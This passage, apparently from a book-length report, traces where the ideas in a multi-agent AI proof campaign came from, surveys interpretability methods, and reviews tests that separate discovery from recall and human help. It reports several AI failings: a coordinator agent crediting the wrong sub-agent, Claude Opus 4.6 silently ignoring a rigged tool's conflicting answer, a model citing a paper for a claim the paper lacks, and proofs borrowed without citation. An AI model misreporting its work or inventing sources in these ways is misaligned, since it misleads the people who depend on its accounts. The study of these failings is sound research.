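The note at 23:48 is more like a presentation, moving from an observation through lemmas to a theorem. After the key inequality, E2 writes that the argument is its earlier theorem about negative eigenvalues "read from the positive side". This connection is a plausible origin for the idea, but the written remark can't have led to the inequality because it comes later in the note. The same thought may have occurred earlier, in the missing text.

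Logs are more useful for ruling out outside sources. Claude searched the files that E2 read at the start and found no mention of Sylvester's law of inertia, which limits each pair to one positive eigenvalue, or of Hugh Montgomery, whose 1973 work on the spacing of zeros supplies the two sums. E2 also never used the network or exchanged messages with another agent during the run, so it must have recalled these ideas from training or worked them out itself.

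### Exposure without proof of influence

The coordinator's idea for the brief has an uncertain origin as well. R4 had reported its negative eigenvalues as an obstacle, and the coordinator did nothing with the report for twelve hours. Then Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", and the coordinator proposed making use of the eigenvalues. It drew on a theory, associated with the mathematicians Pontryagin, Krein and Langer, in which the number of negative directions in a space limits how many solutions of a certain kind can exist.

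According to its history, the coordinator had not read these names anywhere, apart from one unrelated use. But about 21 hours earlier, it had printed and read one-line summaries of the 106 surviving ideas. Several described a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis as a statement about the signs of a finite matrix's eigenvalues, which is close to the idea in the brief. Claude, the volume's editor, writes that no one can tell from the logs whether reading these summaries prompted the new approach.

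A log showing that a model had a similar text in its input is enough to refute a claim that it had never seen one, but it doesn't show that the text influenced the model's output. The coordinator might have thought of the same theory without the summaries, since R4's report already contained the word "Krein".

### The inequality behind two thirds

The sub-agent that found the inequality for two thirds, E2-pairs, was silent for even longer. It read four files, produced nothing visible for 91 minutes, and then spent an hour on numerical experiments. These contradicted a premise of its brief, ruled out a whole group of stronger inequalities and pointed to the form that worked. E2-pairs then wrote down the inequality with a five-line proof, a little over three hours after its launch. This order comes from the text of a chapter in the coordinator's history. A flow chart in the same chapter puts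 the silence directly before the writing of the proof, as though the inequality had come straight out of it.

Part of this route was therefore visible in the experiments. The order of events fits two explanations. E2-pairs may have formed the main idea during the silence and used the experiments to test it, or it may have found the right form by seeing the others fail.

Four minutes after E2-pairs saved the proof, an infrastructure error stopped the run mid-sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the five lines itself and restarted the agent, which then applied the inequality to the zeros. If E2-pairs had not saved its work, the most important step in the campaign might have been lost.

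The brief for this run had come close to the answer. It contained an argument of Montgomery's that assumes the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a zero has multiplicity *m*, meaning that it counts *m* times. Since *m* is a whole number, *m*² is at least 2*m* unless the zero is simple (*m* = 1), in which case *m*² is 2*m* − 1. Summing over all the zeros shows that the sum of the squares is at least 2*N* minus the number of simple zeros. That sum is at most about 4*N*/3, so at least 2*N*/3 of the zeros are simple. The brief also stated that replacing 3*N*/4 by 5*N*/6 in E2's count would give 2(5*N*/6) − *N* = 2*N*/3.

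The obstacle was that eigenvalues aren't whole numbers. The coordinator predicted that the whole-number argument would therefore fail and recommended looking at sums of higher powers instead. It had written down the inequality (*x* − 1)² ≥ 0, which holds for every real number, but rejected it as too weak after trying it on the whole matrix. E2-pairs first used a classical inequality of John von Neumann's to separate the on-line zeros from the off-line pairs, and (*x* − 1)² ≥ 0 was then strong enough.

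In Appendix C, Claude reduces this to saying that the model identified two possible improvements and a fresh agent found the second. That fairly credits E2-pairs, which supplied the missing step against the coordinator's advice. But the summary omits that the agent's brief already contained the target, the arithmetic leading to it and the proof's central inequality. Judging how much a sub-agent discovered requires reading its brief as well as its report.

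### Who repaired the proof

The coordinator's history marks two places where the coordinator credited the wrong agent in its later summaries. One concerns a gap in E2's proof. E2 had wrongly assumed that its test functions, the building blocks of the matrix, were nearly perpendicular to one another, which would have made it safe to convert the matrix to perpendicular coordinates. The repair was to leave out the conversion, because the number of positive eigenvalues is the same in any coordinates.

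The coordinator credited this repair to a reviewer labelled D, and Appendix C does the same. According to the logs, reviewer A found the gap and proposed the repair, B noticed the gap independently, and D worked out the details after reading the earlier reviews.

The E2 transcript shows that E2 had already converted a matrix in this way at 22:26 on the first evening and got 33 negative eigenvalues that should not have been there. Two minutes later, it counted the eigenvalues of the unconverted matrix, and the 33 disappeared. E2 had therefore met a closely related problem and avoided it in practice, but two hours later it wrote a proof that relied on the faulty conversion. The coordinator's history doesn't connect this episode with the repair. Claude drew the connection in its notes on the transcript and marked it as an editorial judgement.

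The other slip was that the coordinator credited reviewer Y with a simplified version of the final count, which turns the inequality into two thirds. E2-pairs had written that version a quarter of an hour before Y first read it. Y contributed a different arrangement of the inequality's proof, which it produced without seeing the original, and a description of the cases where the two sides are equal.

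Both times, the credit went to an agent that handled the idea later. This may be because the coordinator, according to the history, usually read a sub-agent's final message and rarely its files, so the last agent to write clearly about an idea could look like its source. People who run large research groups make the same mistake, but here the logs contain the files and their times, so a second reading could correct it.

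Appendix C also leaves out the most cautious review. Reviewer X was at least 99% confident in the inequality but only about 40% confident in the full claim of two thirds, because it depended heavily on the estimate from the primes. Claude instead quotes the coordinator's later judgement that the result was "probably true". The theorem was correct, so X was too pessimistic, but the omission makes the reviewers look more united than they were. A history of the search should include how uncertain they were before the result was checked in Lean.

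### What the logs can correct

The errors a reader can confirm in these accounts all concern outward events, such as what a brief contained, what Sumner typed and who first proposed a repair. The case is fairly encouraging about accounts of such events, because the brief settled the dispute over the goal and the provenance study found mistakes about credit that had already reached the paper. But Claude made the mistake about the goal even though it had the complete transcript to work from. Access to a log doesn't make an account accurate unless somebody checks the account against it line by line, and here Claude itself usually did the checking.

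E2's files are good evidence of its written reasoning up to the turning point. They contain its reasons for abandoning the planned route, which it wrote down at the time, but not the thinking that led to the new count. They also contain its later worries about its proof, the first of which was that the result seemed too strong to be new. If the software had saved the thinking text, a few outside researchers could now compare it with the note, but they still wouldn't know whether the text was faithful to the computation.

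The logs contain no activations, so they offer no evidence about internal computation. Nobody has found mistakes in what the accounts say about Claude's thinking, but that does not show they are more accurate about thinking than about credit. Appendix C describes E2 as "noticing" that the bound it wanted was empty while the reverse count was not. The times in the logs fit that description, but they would fit equally well if E2 had thought of the reverse count first and withheld it until the numbers came in.

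## Tracing a search inside the network

Someone with Claude's weights and the full text of E2's run, including the missing thinking, could recompute the activations from E2's silent 37 minutes. They could also delete the out-of-place column and rerun the search, or change an activation and see whether the new way of counting still appeared. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute, have developed methods for all three. These methods don't depend on the model's own description of its work, but each answers a narrower question than how the system found the proof.

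### A small network that researchers fully understand

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small one-layer transformer they had trained adds numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, a total that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, it converts the input *a* into the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them using trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives the angle for *a* + *b*. To score a possible answer *c*, it takes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*, which is 1 when *c* is correct.

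An answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 at the lowest frequency. The network therefore adds up the scores from a handful of frequencies, and only the correct answer gets 1 on all of them. The network failed when the researchers removed those frequencies, but still worked when they removed the others.

Nobody has an explanation this complete for how a large language model finds a proof. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that similar networks can learn a different procedure even for this small task, so researchers had to look inside each network to tell which procedure it used.

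### Rerunning a trace from one sentence

The simplest method is to rerun a trace with and without one sentence, leaving the network unchanged. In the runs without it, the model writes another sentence in its place. If 80 of 100 continuations succeed with the original sentence and 30 of 100 succeed without it, the sentence raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, give or take about 12 for chance.

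Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole distributions of answers. If we count only success and failure, the example gives

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58,

and a sentence that made no difference would score 0. The researchers also discard continuations whose replacement sentence means much the same as the original. Without this filter, the effect can look too small. If half the replacements were paraphrases that succeeded 80% of the time and the other half succeeded 30% of the time, the overall rate without the sentence would be 55%, and the effect would seem to be 25 points instead of 50.

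When the method was applied to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on difficult school mathematics, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt typically mattered more than sentences that calculated. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. Its chances of success fell steadily until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs only 19 bits because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation it was planning.

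Resampling can mislead when an idea has several causes. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that models often regenerate a deleted idea, so a sentence can score close to zero even when its idea was essential. The paper therefore counts how many times researchers must remove the idea before it stops coming back, and measures what happens when it is absent from the whole trace. If an idea in a proof keeps returning, that suggests the model was likely to reach it anyway, and that an explanation that credits one inspired sentence would be wrong.

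Bogdan and colleagues also tried a quicker test that intervenes inside the network. Attention is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of later sentences changed. In the base-16 trace, this linked the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer to the point where the model identified the discrepancy. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. This is too weak to replace resampling, though the test can help researchers choose which sentences to resample.

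### Reading a plan before the model writes it

Resampling detects the influence of ideas already in the text. To look for them earlier, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model from its activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model has settled on a yes-or-no answer before it starts reasoning. The researchers record the activations at the last token before the reasoning begins, and average them separately for questions the model goes on to answer yes and those it answers no. They then subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction. If activations on new questions point more strongly in that direction when the model goes on to answer yes, its answer was predictable before it wrote any reasoning.

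A probe can predict the model's answer before the model has computed it, if the probe has picked up features of the question that will later lead the model to "yes". Researchers therefore also push the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of predicting the final answer from a partial trace in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B: using a probe, making the model answer early, and giving a monitor only the text. If a probe could identify the answer a fifth of the way through and the monitor only near the end, most of the trace would be a poor guide to when the model reached it. Li and colleagues found gaps of this kind with the logit lens, which, unlike a probe, needs no trained classifier.

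For proofs, a probe would need a different target, because the model is given the conclusion at the start. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes on intermediate facts, such as which arithmetic operation a step uses. Researchers could similarly label many traces by proof method and test whether a probe detects "induction" before the model mentions it. But the same paper cautions that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, for example, the classifier could find the disturbed sentence while the model was still guessing.

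The need for labelled examples is a more serious obstacle to studying discoveries. Researchers can collect thousands of examples of induction, but before Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had a set of examples labelled "use a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity".

Lisa Schut and colleagues found a partial way around this in AlphaZero's chess network. In each chosen position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them. They kept directions that seemed to represent concepts absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Then they tested four leading grandmasters on positions that illustrated these concepts, let them study AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four improved, but there was no control group,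 so some of the gain may have come from practice.

AlphaProof's search tree also contains preferred and rejected branches, so a similar comparison should be possible for proofs. It could reveal a general preference that mathematicians have no name for, but it would not explain why the prover produced a particular idea for a particular problem. Even the grandmasters received their concepts as sets of positions rather than definitions.

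### Following influence from one feature to the next

To explain a single choice, researchers need to know which internal quantities led to it. Attribution graphs are the most developed method for this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". The researchers then run the substitute on one prompt, add correction terms so that its output exactly matches the original network's, and hold the attention patterns fixed.

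With these held fixed, the influences on a feature add up. If the "Texas" feature contributes 1.0 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the "say a capital" feature contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes −0.3, the total is 1.5. A graph that shows every contribution as an arrow can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The researchers typically keep only a tenth of the features and other nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

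The graph describes the substitute network, so the last step is to test it on the real one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed Dallas leading to Texas and Texas to Austin, with a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the researchers could predict which answer the swap should produce.

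Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method. The main reason for caution is still that it succeeded on about one prompt in four in the original study. At that rate, researchers who tried it on ten turning points in a proof could expect to understand two or three. Without corrections, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match, but they are numbers without an interpretation. In the graph for one disguised request for malicious code, they accounted for almost everything at the tokens of the request.

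The original method holds attention fixed, so its graph doesn't show why the network attended to a particular earlier word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model continues with "Sally", and the graph only traces this to the earlier "Sally". This omission matters even more for mathematics, where the question is often why the model went back to a lemma from forty pages earlier. The method could show that the lemma contributed to the next step, but not how the network selected it from everything else in the trace.

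### Turning activations into sentences

Even when an attribution graph works, an expert needs an hour or two to understand it. Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that receive activations from another model and answer questions about them. One could ask such an oracle whether the other model had considered induction.

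However, a fluent answer may come from the wrong source. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines another problem, fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention an idea therefore isn't good evidence that the idea was absent.

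In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second checks the description by trying to reproduce the activation from it alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match, their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

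In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. A separate attribution graph supported this. The same approach could help with E2. If descriptions of the model's activations mentioned using positive eigenvalues to count zeros before it had read the table, the table could not have been the source of the idea.

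The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at the end of the first line. The new ending appeared about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. A second test provides better evidence because the edit did not contain the desired answer. Claude was asked for an odd number, but the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude much more likely to give an odd number.

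Many details in the descriptions are still false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were more reliable than details and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. However, they could check only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of the model's internal reasoning.

A good reconstruction score doesn't solve this problem. Before the main training, the two copies learn from Claude's guesses about what a model would represent at each point in a text. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers told Claude to make these guesses false. The resulting system scored 0.68 even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible, while a system trained on ordinary guesses scored 0.70. Even with ordinary guesses, the share of plausible claims fell from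 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

Both systems usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were considerably better, with 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details judged plausible. A claim that Claude was thinking of a particular lemma on page 40 is about a detail, so researchers would need to confirm it by intervention before including it in the history of a proof.

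### Reading the neurons themselves

With both trained features and written descriptions, researchers study the model through a second system. They adopted trained features because individual neurons, the network's basic units, often respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, some researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable.

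In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of one large open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge using these descriptions could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

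Part of the earlier confusion may have come from looking at what makes a neuron fire rather than at what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

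*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly through neurons and found them as sparse as circuits built from one common type of trained feature. If this result holds up, researchers could avoid the errors that a substitute network introduces, though they would still have to explain attention.

Large models are still complex despite these results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The 2.9% figure is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Removing the activations behind a rare mathematical idea could leave that average almost unchanged, so researchers need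 to repeat the test at the key steps of real proofs.

### Thirty-one million tokens

Most of these methods explain one token or one sentence at a time, but Claude's August work on zeta zeros produced 31 million tokens of output. Resampling one sentence halfway through such a search, with 100 complete continuations for each of two conditions, would produce 3.1 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as the search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and they consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A person who spent an hour on an attribution graph for each token of the search would need more than 3,500 years.

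Faster computers and teams of AI agents can reduce these times, but they can't by themselves turn 31 million local explanations into an explanation of the search. A mathematician who wants to know why Claude started counting positive eigenvalues needs a short list of causes, some of which may have occurred hours apart and come from different agents' work.

Some newer tools are better suited to long traces. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* explains that older attribution tools become very slow on long traces and tend to attribute the output to the model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input. Its method, FlashTrace, analyses whole spans of text at once and traces influence back through the reasoning, which cuts the computation from hours to seconds. Researchers could use a tool like this to find perhaps twenty candidate turning points, resample those, and reserve attribution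 graphs for the few tokens where a new idea first appears. Each resampled run could stop after a few thousand tokens, which is enough to see whether the idea turns up.

This approach will miss turning points that barely show in the text. If a model rejects a promising method within a single run of the network, no sentence records the decision, so a search for influential sentences won't find it. Researchers could look for these moments by running probes that take little compute over the whole trace, but the probes would only detect methods the researchers had thought to label.

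### What a sufficient explanation would predict

A sufficient explanation of a search would predict what the system would have done if some part of its input or computation had been different. The model that proved the theorem about odd numbers did so by writing the list backwards. A researcher might propose that after the first pairing failed, the network represented the total as unchanged by reversal, and that this made it likely to reverse the list. If so, weakening that representation should make the reversal rare without making the model worse at induction. Strengthening it in a run that was heading for induction should make the reversal more likely.

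The explanation should also predict mistakes. Reversing the list works for odd numbers because all the pairs have the same total. It doesn't work for squares because the totals differ. In the list 1, 4, 9, 16, the outer pair adds up to 17 and the inner pair to 13. If the network detects only that reversal leaves the sum of the list unchanged, the model will often try reversal on squares and get stuck, whereas it won't if the network also compares the pairs first. Both explanations fit the original proof, so a new problem is needed to tell which is right.

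A mathematician who has read the trace but knows nothing about the activations could also make some of these predictions, so the internal explanation's predictions have to be more accurate than the mathematician's. If the mathematician's predicted success rates are off by 10 percentage points on average and the explanation's by 9, looking inside the network has added almost nothing. If the explanation's are off by only 2, looking inside has revealed something that the text doesn't show.

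Because models choose tokens partly at random, even a perfect explanation would predict only probabilities, not the exact search. If the reversal had a 3% chance of appearing, an explanation could show why the chance was 3%, but whether it appeared this time also depended on luck and the number of attempts. These chances multiply over a long search, so a search that depended on five choices, each with a 30% chance, would follow that exact path about once in 400 attempts. But other choices might also have led to a proof, so the path a system took can be very unlikely even when its success was not. To find out how likely success was, researchers have to follow some of the paths the system didn't take.

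## Telling discovery from recall and from human help

A system can also be likely to succeed because somebody had already proved the theorem and the proof reached the system. The model may have learned the proof in training and recalled it, or the agent may have looked it up during the run. In other cases the theorem is new, but a person with a good idea of how to prove it steered the search. People usually call a proof a discovery only when its main idea came from none of these sources, and many real cases mix discovery with recall or human help.

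Lean checks a proof the same way whether the system discovered it, recalled it, looked it up or had help from a person. A complete log of the run can reveal a lookup or human help, but not recall, because the model learned the text in training, before the run began. To detect recall, someone has to search the training data or the literature, or set a problem whose solution the model can't have read.

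Bylines do little to show who had which idea, because they follow company policy. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI now signs its mathematics papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, has no paper and therefore no byline.

### Ten Erdős problems listed as open

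Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck praised GPT-5 for noticing that somebody had solved one of the "open" problems 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke followed up by posting that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more.

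Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim. Bloom, who owns the site, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which he hadn't known about. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

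Sellke's wording was accurate, but "listed as open" became "previously unsolved" when Weil passed it on. "Finding a solution" can mean either locating a paper or constructing a proof, which added to the confusion. Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references, as a good literature search should, and a person had described the problems as unsolved.

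GPT-5's original answers would have prevented the confusion because they cited the papers containing the proofs. If somebody had instead translated those proofs into Lean and posted only the code, it would have compiled, and the ten problems would have looked newly solved.

AI systems have since proved statements from Bloom's list themselves. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with proofs in Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each attempted 68 conjectures once, and only GPT-6 Astra resolved any, disproving one with a counterexample and proving another. A system can't pass these tests by pointing to a paper, but it could pass by reworking an argument from a paper that Bloom had missed. The other four models' failure is weak evidence that Astra didn't do this, since forgotten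 papers were probably as available to them as to Astra. But a stronger model may also be better at recalling what it has read.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians started the First Proof project to distinguish solving a problem from finding an existing solution. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered but never discussed in public. They posted the encrypted answers online and released the key about a week later. AI companies and the public could try the questions before then.

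Even with these precautions, information about the answers was available. Martin Hairer had once put a very short sketch of the proof for one question on a homepage. ChatGPT quoted the sketch and wrongly called it a detailed proof. Tamara Kolda received an answer more efficient than Kolda's own. A search for a few technical terms then turned up the main idea in an earlier paper. The model may have learned the idea from that paper or another source, or worked it out.

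The first round also had no enforced rules about human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that its process wasn't as clean as in a controlled evaluation. OpenAI's staff suggested strategies to the model, asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate" these exchanges, but readers can't use a reconstruction to measure how much the staff helped. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself.

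For the second round, the organisers therefore ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without further interaction. It had to use publicly available models and record its input, output and reasoning tokens, and the organisers published the logs. Problem authors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless the provider kept no data. Before the test, each author wrote down what was new about the human solution and how hard it was. The organisers also tried the problems on several models and dropped two problems, one because the answer followed immediately from a published result and the other because a model's search found a paper that led quickly to the answer.

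| | First round (February 2026) | Second round (May–June 2026) | Third round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ran the systems** | participants | organisers | organisers |
| **Human help during the run** | no enforced rules | none | none |
| **Grading** | public discussion | expert referees who didn't know which system wrote what | the same, with negative marks for wrong answers |
| **Problems solved by at least one system** | at least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

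The authors' advance statements were useful evidence. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a band of paper can be twisted and joined into a Möbius band only if it is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for a similar theorem about a different class of maps, so that nobody could just cite the published one. He predicted that a system would have to either devise its own proof or recognise his paper and translate its argument. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument. Two of them reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper.

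Shared labels are better evidence of borrowing than a shared strategy, because two people can independently find the same strategy but would seldom choose the same four letters for the same objects. The labels don't show whether the model remembered the paper or looked it up during the run, which the rules allowed, but the log could.

For other solutions, it was harder to tell recall from discovery. Two answers to a problem in computability theory resembled published work by Turetsky but didn't mention it. A referee wrote that the omission was serious "if the AI system was aware of" that work. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a proposition to a real paper that doesn't contain it, so a model can also present an invention as something it has read. The clearest evidence of novelty was a proof by a system called ProofCouncil, for a problem about a randomly disturbed equation.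 The proof differed from the unpublished human one and established a stronger intermediate result. It combined a known lemma with a classical approach, but the referees considered the combination new.

First Proof (2026) announced that by the third round, ProofCouncil had reached 9 out of 10 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 7. The referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Inadequate citations can hide recall, as in the unit distance proof, where the model's own response named neither Hajir nor Maire.

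The rules of the last two rounds exclude human help and copying fairly well. No participant could steer a run or choose the best of many attempts, and a system could not copy a published solution that the authors and organisers knew about, though they, like Bloom, can't know every paper. A system can also borrow most of an argument from a closely related theorem, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five systems in the third round had web search switched on.

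People also help before the run by designing the harness, the program that decides how to call the models and check their work. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists ProofCouncil's main models as two versions of Astra and three models from other companies. The two extra problems ProofCouncil solved are therefore a rough measure of what the harness added, but they also reflect the other models and about fifty times the cost. The designers hadn't seen the problems, so their help had to be general. Every problem also came with the assurance that a short proof existed, which a researcher working on an open problem doesn't have.

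### Searching for a source

When a result appears outside such a test, people have to look for its source afterwards. The most direct method is to search the training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's own OLMo models, whose training text is public. It finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows the documents in which they appear.

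The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training text in advance by the words that follow it. The program looks up a phrase as one would in a dictionary, halving the remaining range at each step, so searching four trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

Suppose an OLMo model proves the theorem about odd numbers. OLMoTrace would probably match the sentence "the sum of the first n odd numbers is n²" to many documents, but that would show only that the sentence is common. A 60-word match with an unusual example would be much stronger evidence of copying. OLMoTrace would find no long match if the model had learned the proof from a German textbook and written it in English, or if it had changed the notation, because the search compares words and not arguments.

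Influence functions don't depend on matching words. They estimate how the probability of an output *y* would change if a training example *z* had counted slightly more in training. The usual formula is

influence of *z* on *y* = ∇log *p*(*y*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*z*).

The last term, ∇log *p*(*z*), is the direction in which the weights would move to make the training example more probable. *H* measures how sharply the training error curves around the final weights, and its inverse turns that direction into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The first term measures how much that move would raise the probability of the output.

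The estimate can be slightly off even for a model with one weight. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of nine 10s and one 20, which is 11. The formula predicts that removing the 20 would lower the weight by (20 − 11)/10 = 0.9, to 10.1. Retraining without the 20 gives exactly 10. For a large language model, *H* has far too many entries to store, so researchers approximate it, which makes the estimate rougher.

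Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential examples often shared a theme with the output but not its wording, and were sometimes in a different language. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For mathematical questions it rarely did, and the influential documents tended to demonstrate a method, such as how to calculate a slope. If the same holds for research problems, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model recalled a proof, because the model may have learned each technique from many documents and combined the techniques for the first time.

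Outsiders can't use either tool on Claude or GPT-6, because they need the training data, and influence functions also need the weights. Outsiders can search the literature, as Kolda did, and language models have made such searches much better. But a failed search is only moderate evidence that a solution is new. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all problems listed as open have a solution in print, and that a careful search finds 70% of those solutions. A failed search then lowers the probability of an existing solution from 50% to 23%. Even if the solution is new, its main idea may still come from a paper on another problem, which nobody would find by searching for the theorem.

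### The dispute over the fluid equations

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result involved recall, retrieval and human help. The official problem has four versions, and settling any of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth. Versions C and D require a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might be the key to constructing a breakdown.

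Their constructions used rough forces, which the prize problem doesn't allow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, extended the programme to smooth forces. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster credits the programme's basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and says that neither he, Alpöge nor a language model proposed the programme.

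When OpenAI told Buckmaster in early September that it had a breakdown for Navier-Stokes with a smooth force, he became suspicious. He knew of almost nobody else taking that route and thought a model given only the problem statement wouldn't find it within days. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI used their data, and says he is accusing no one.

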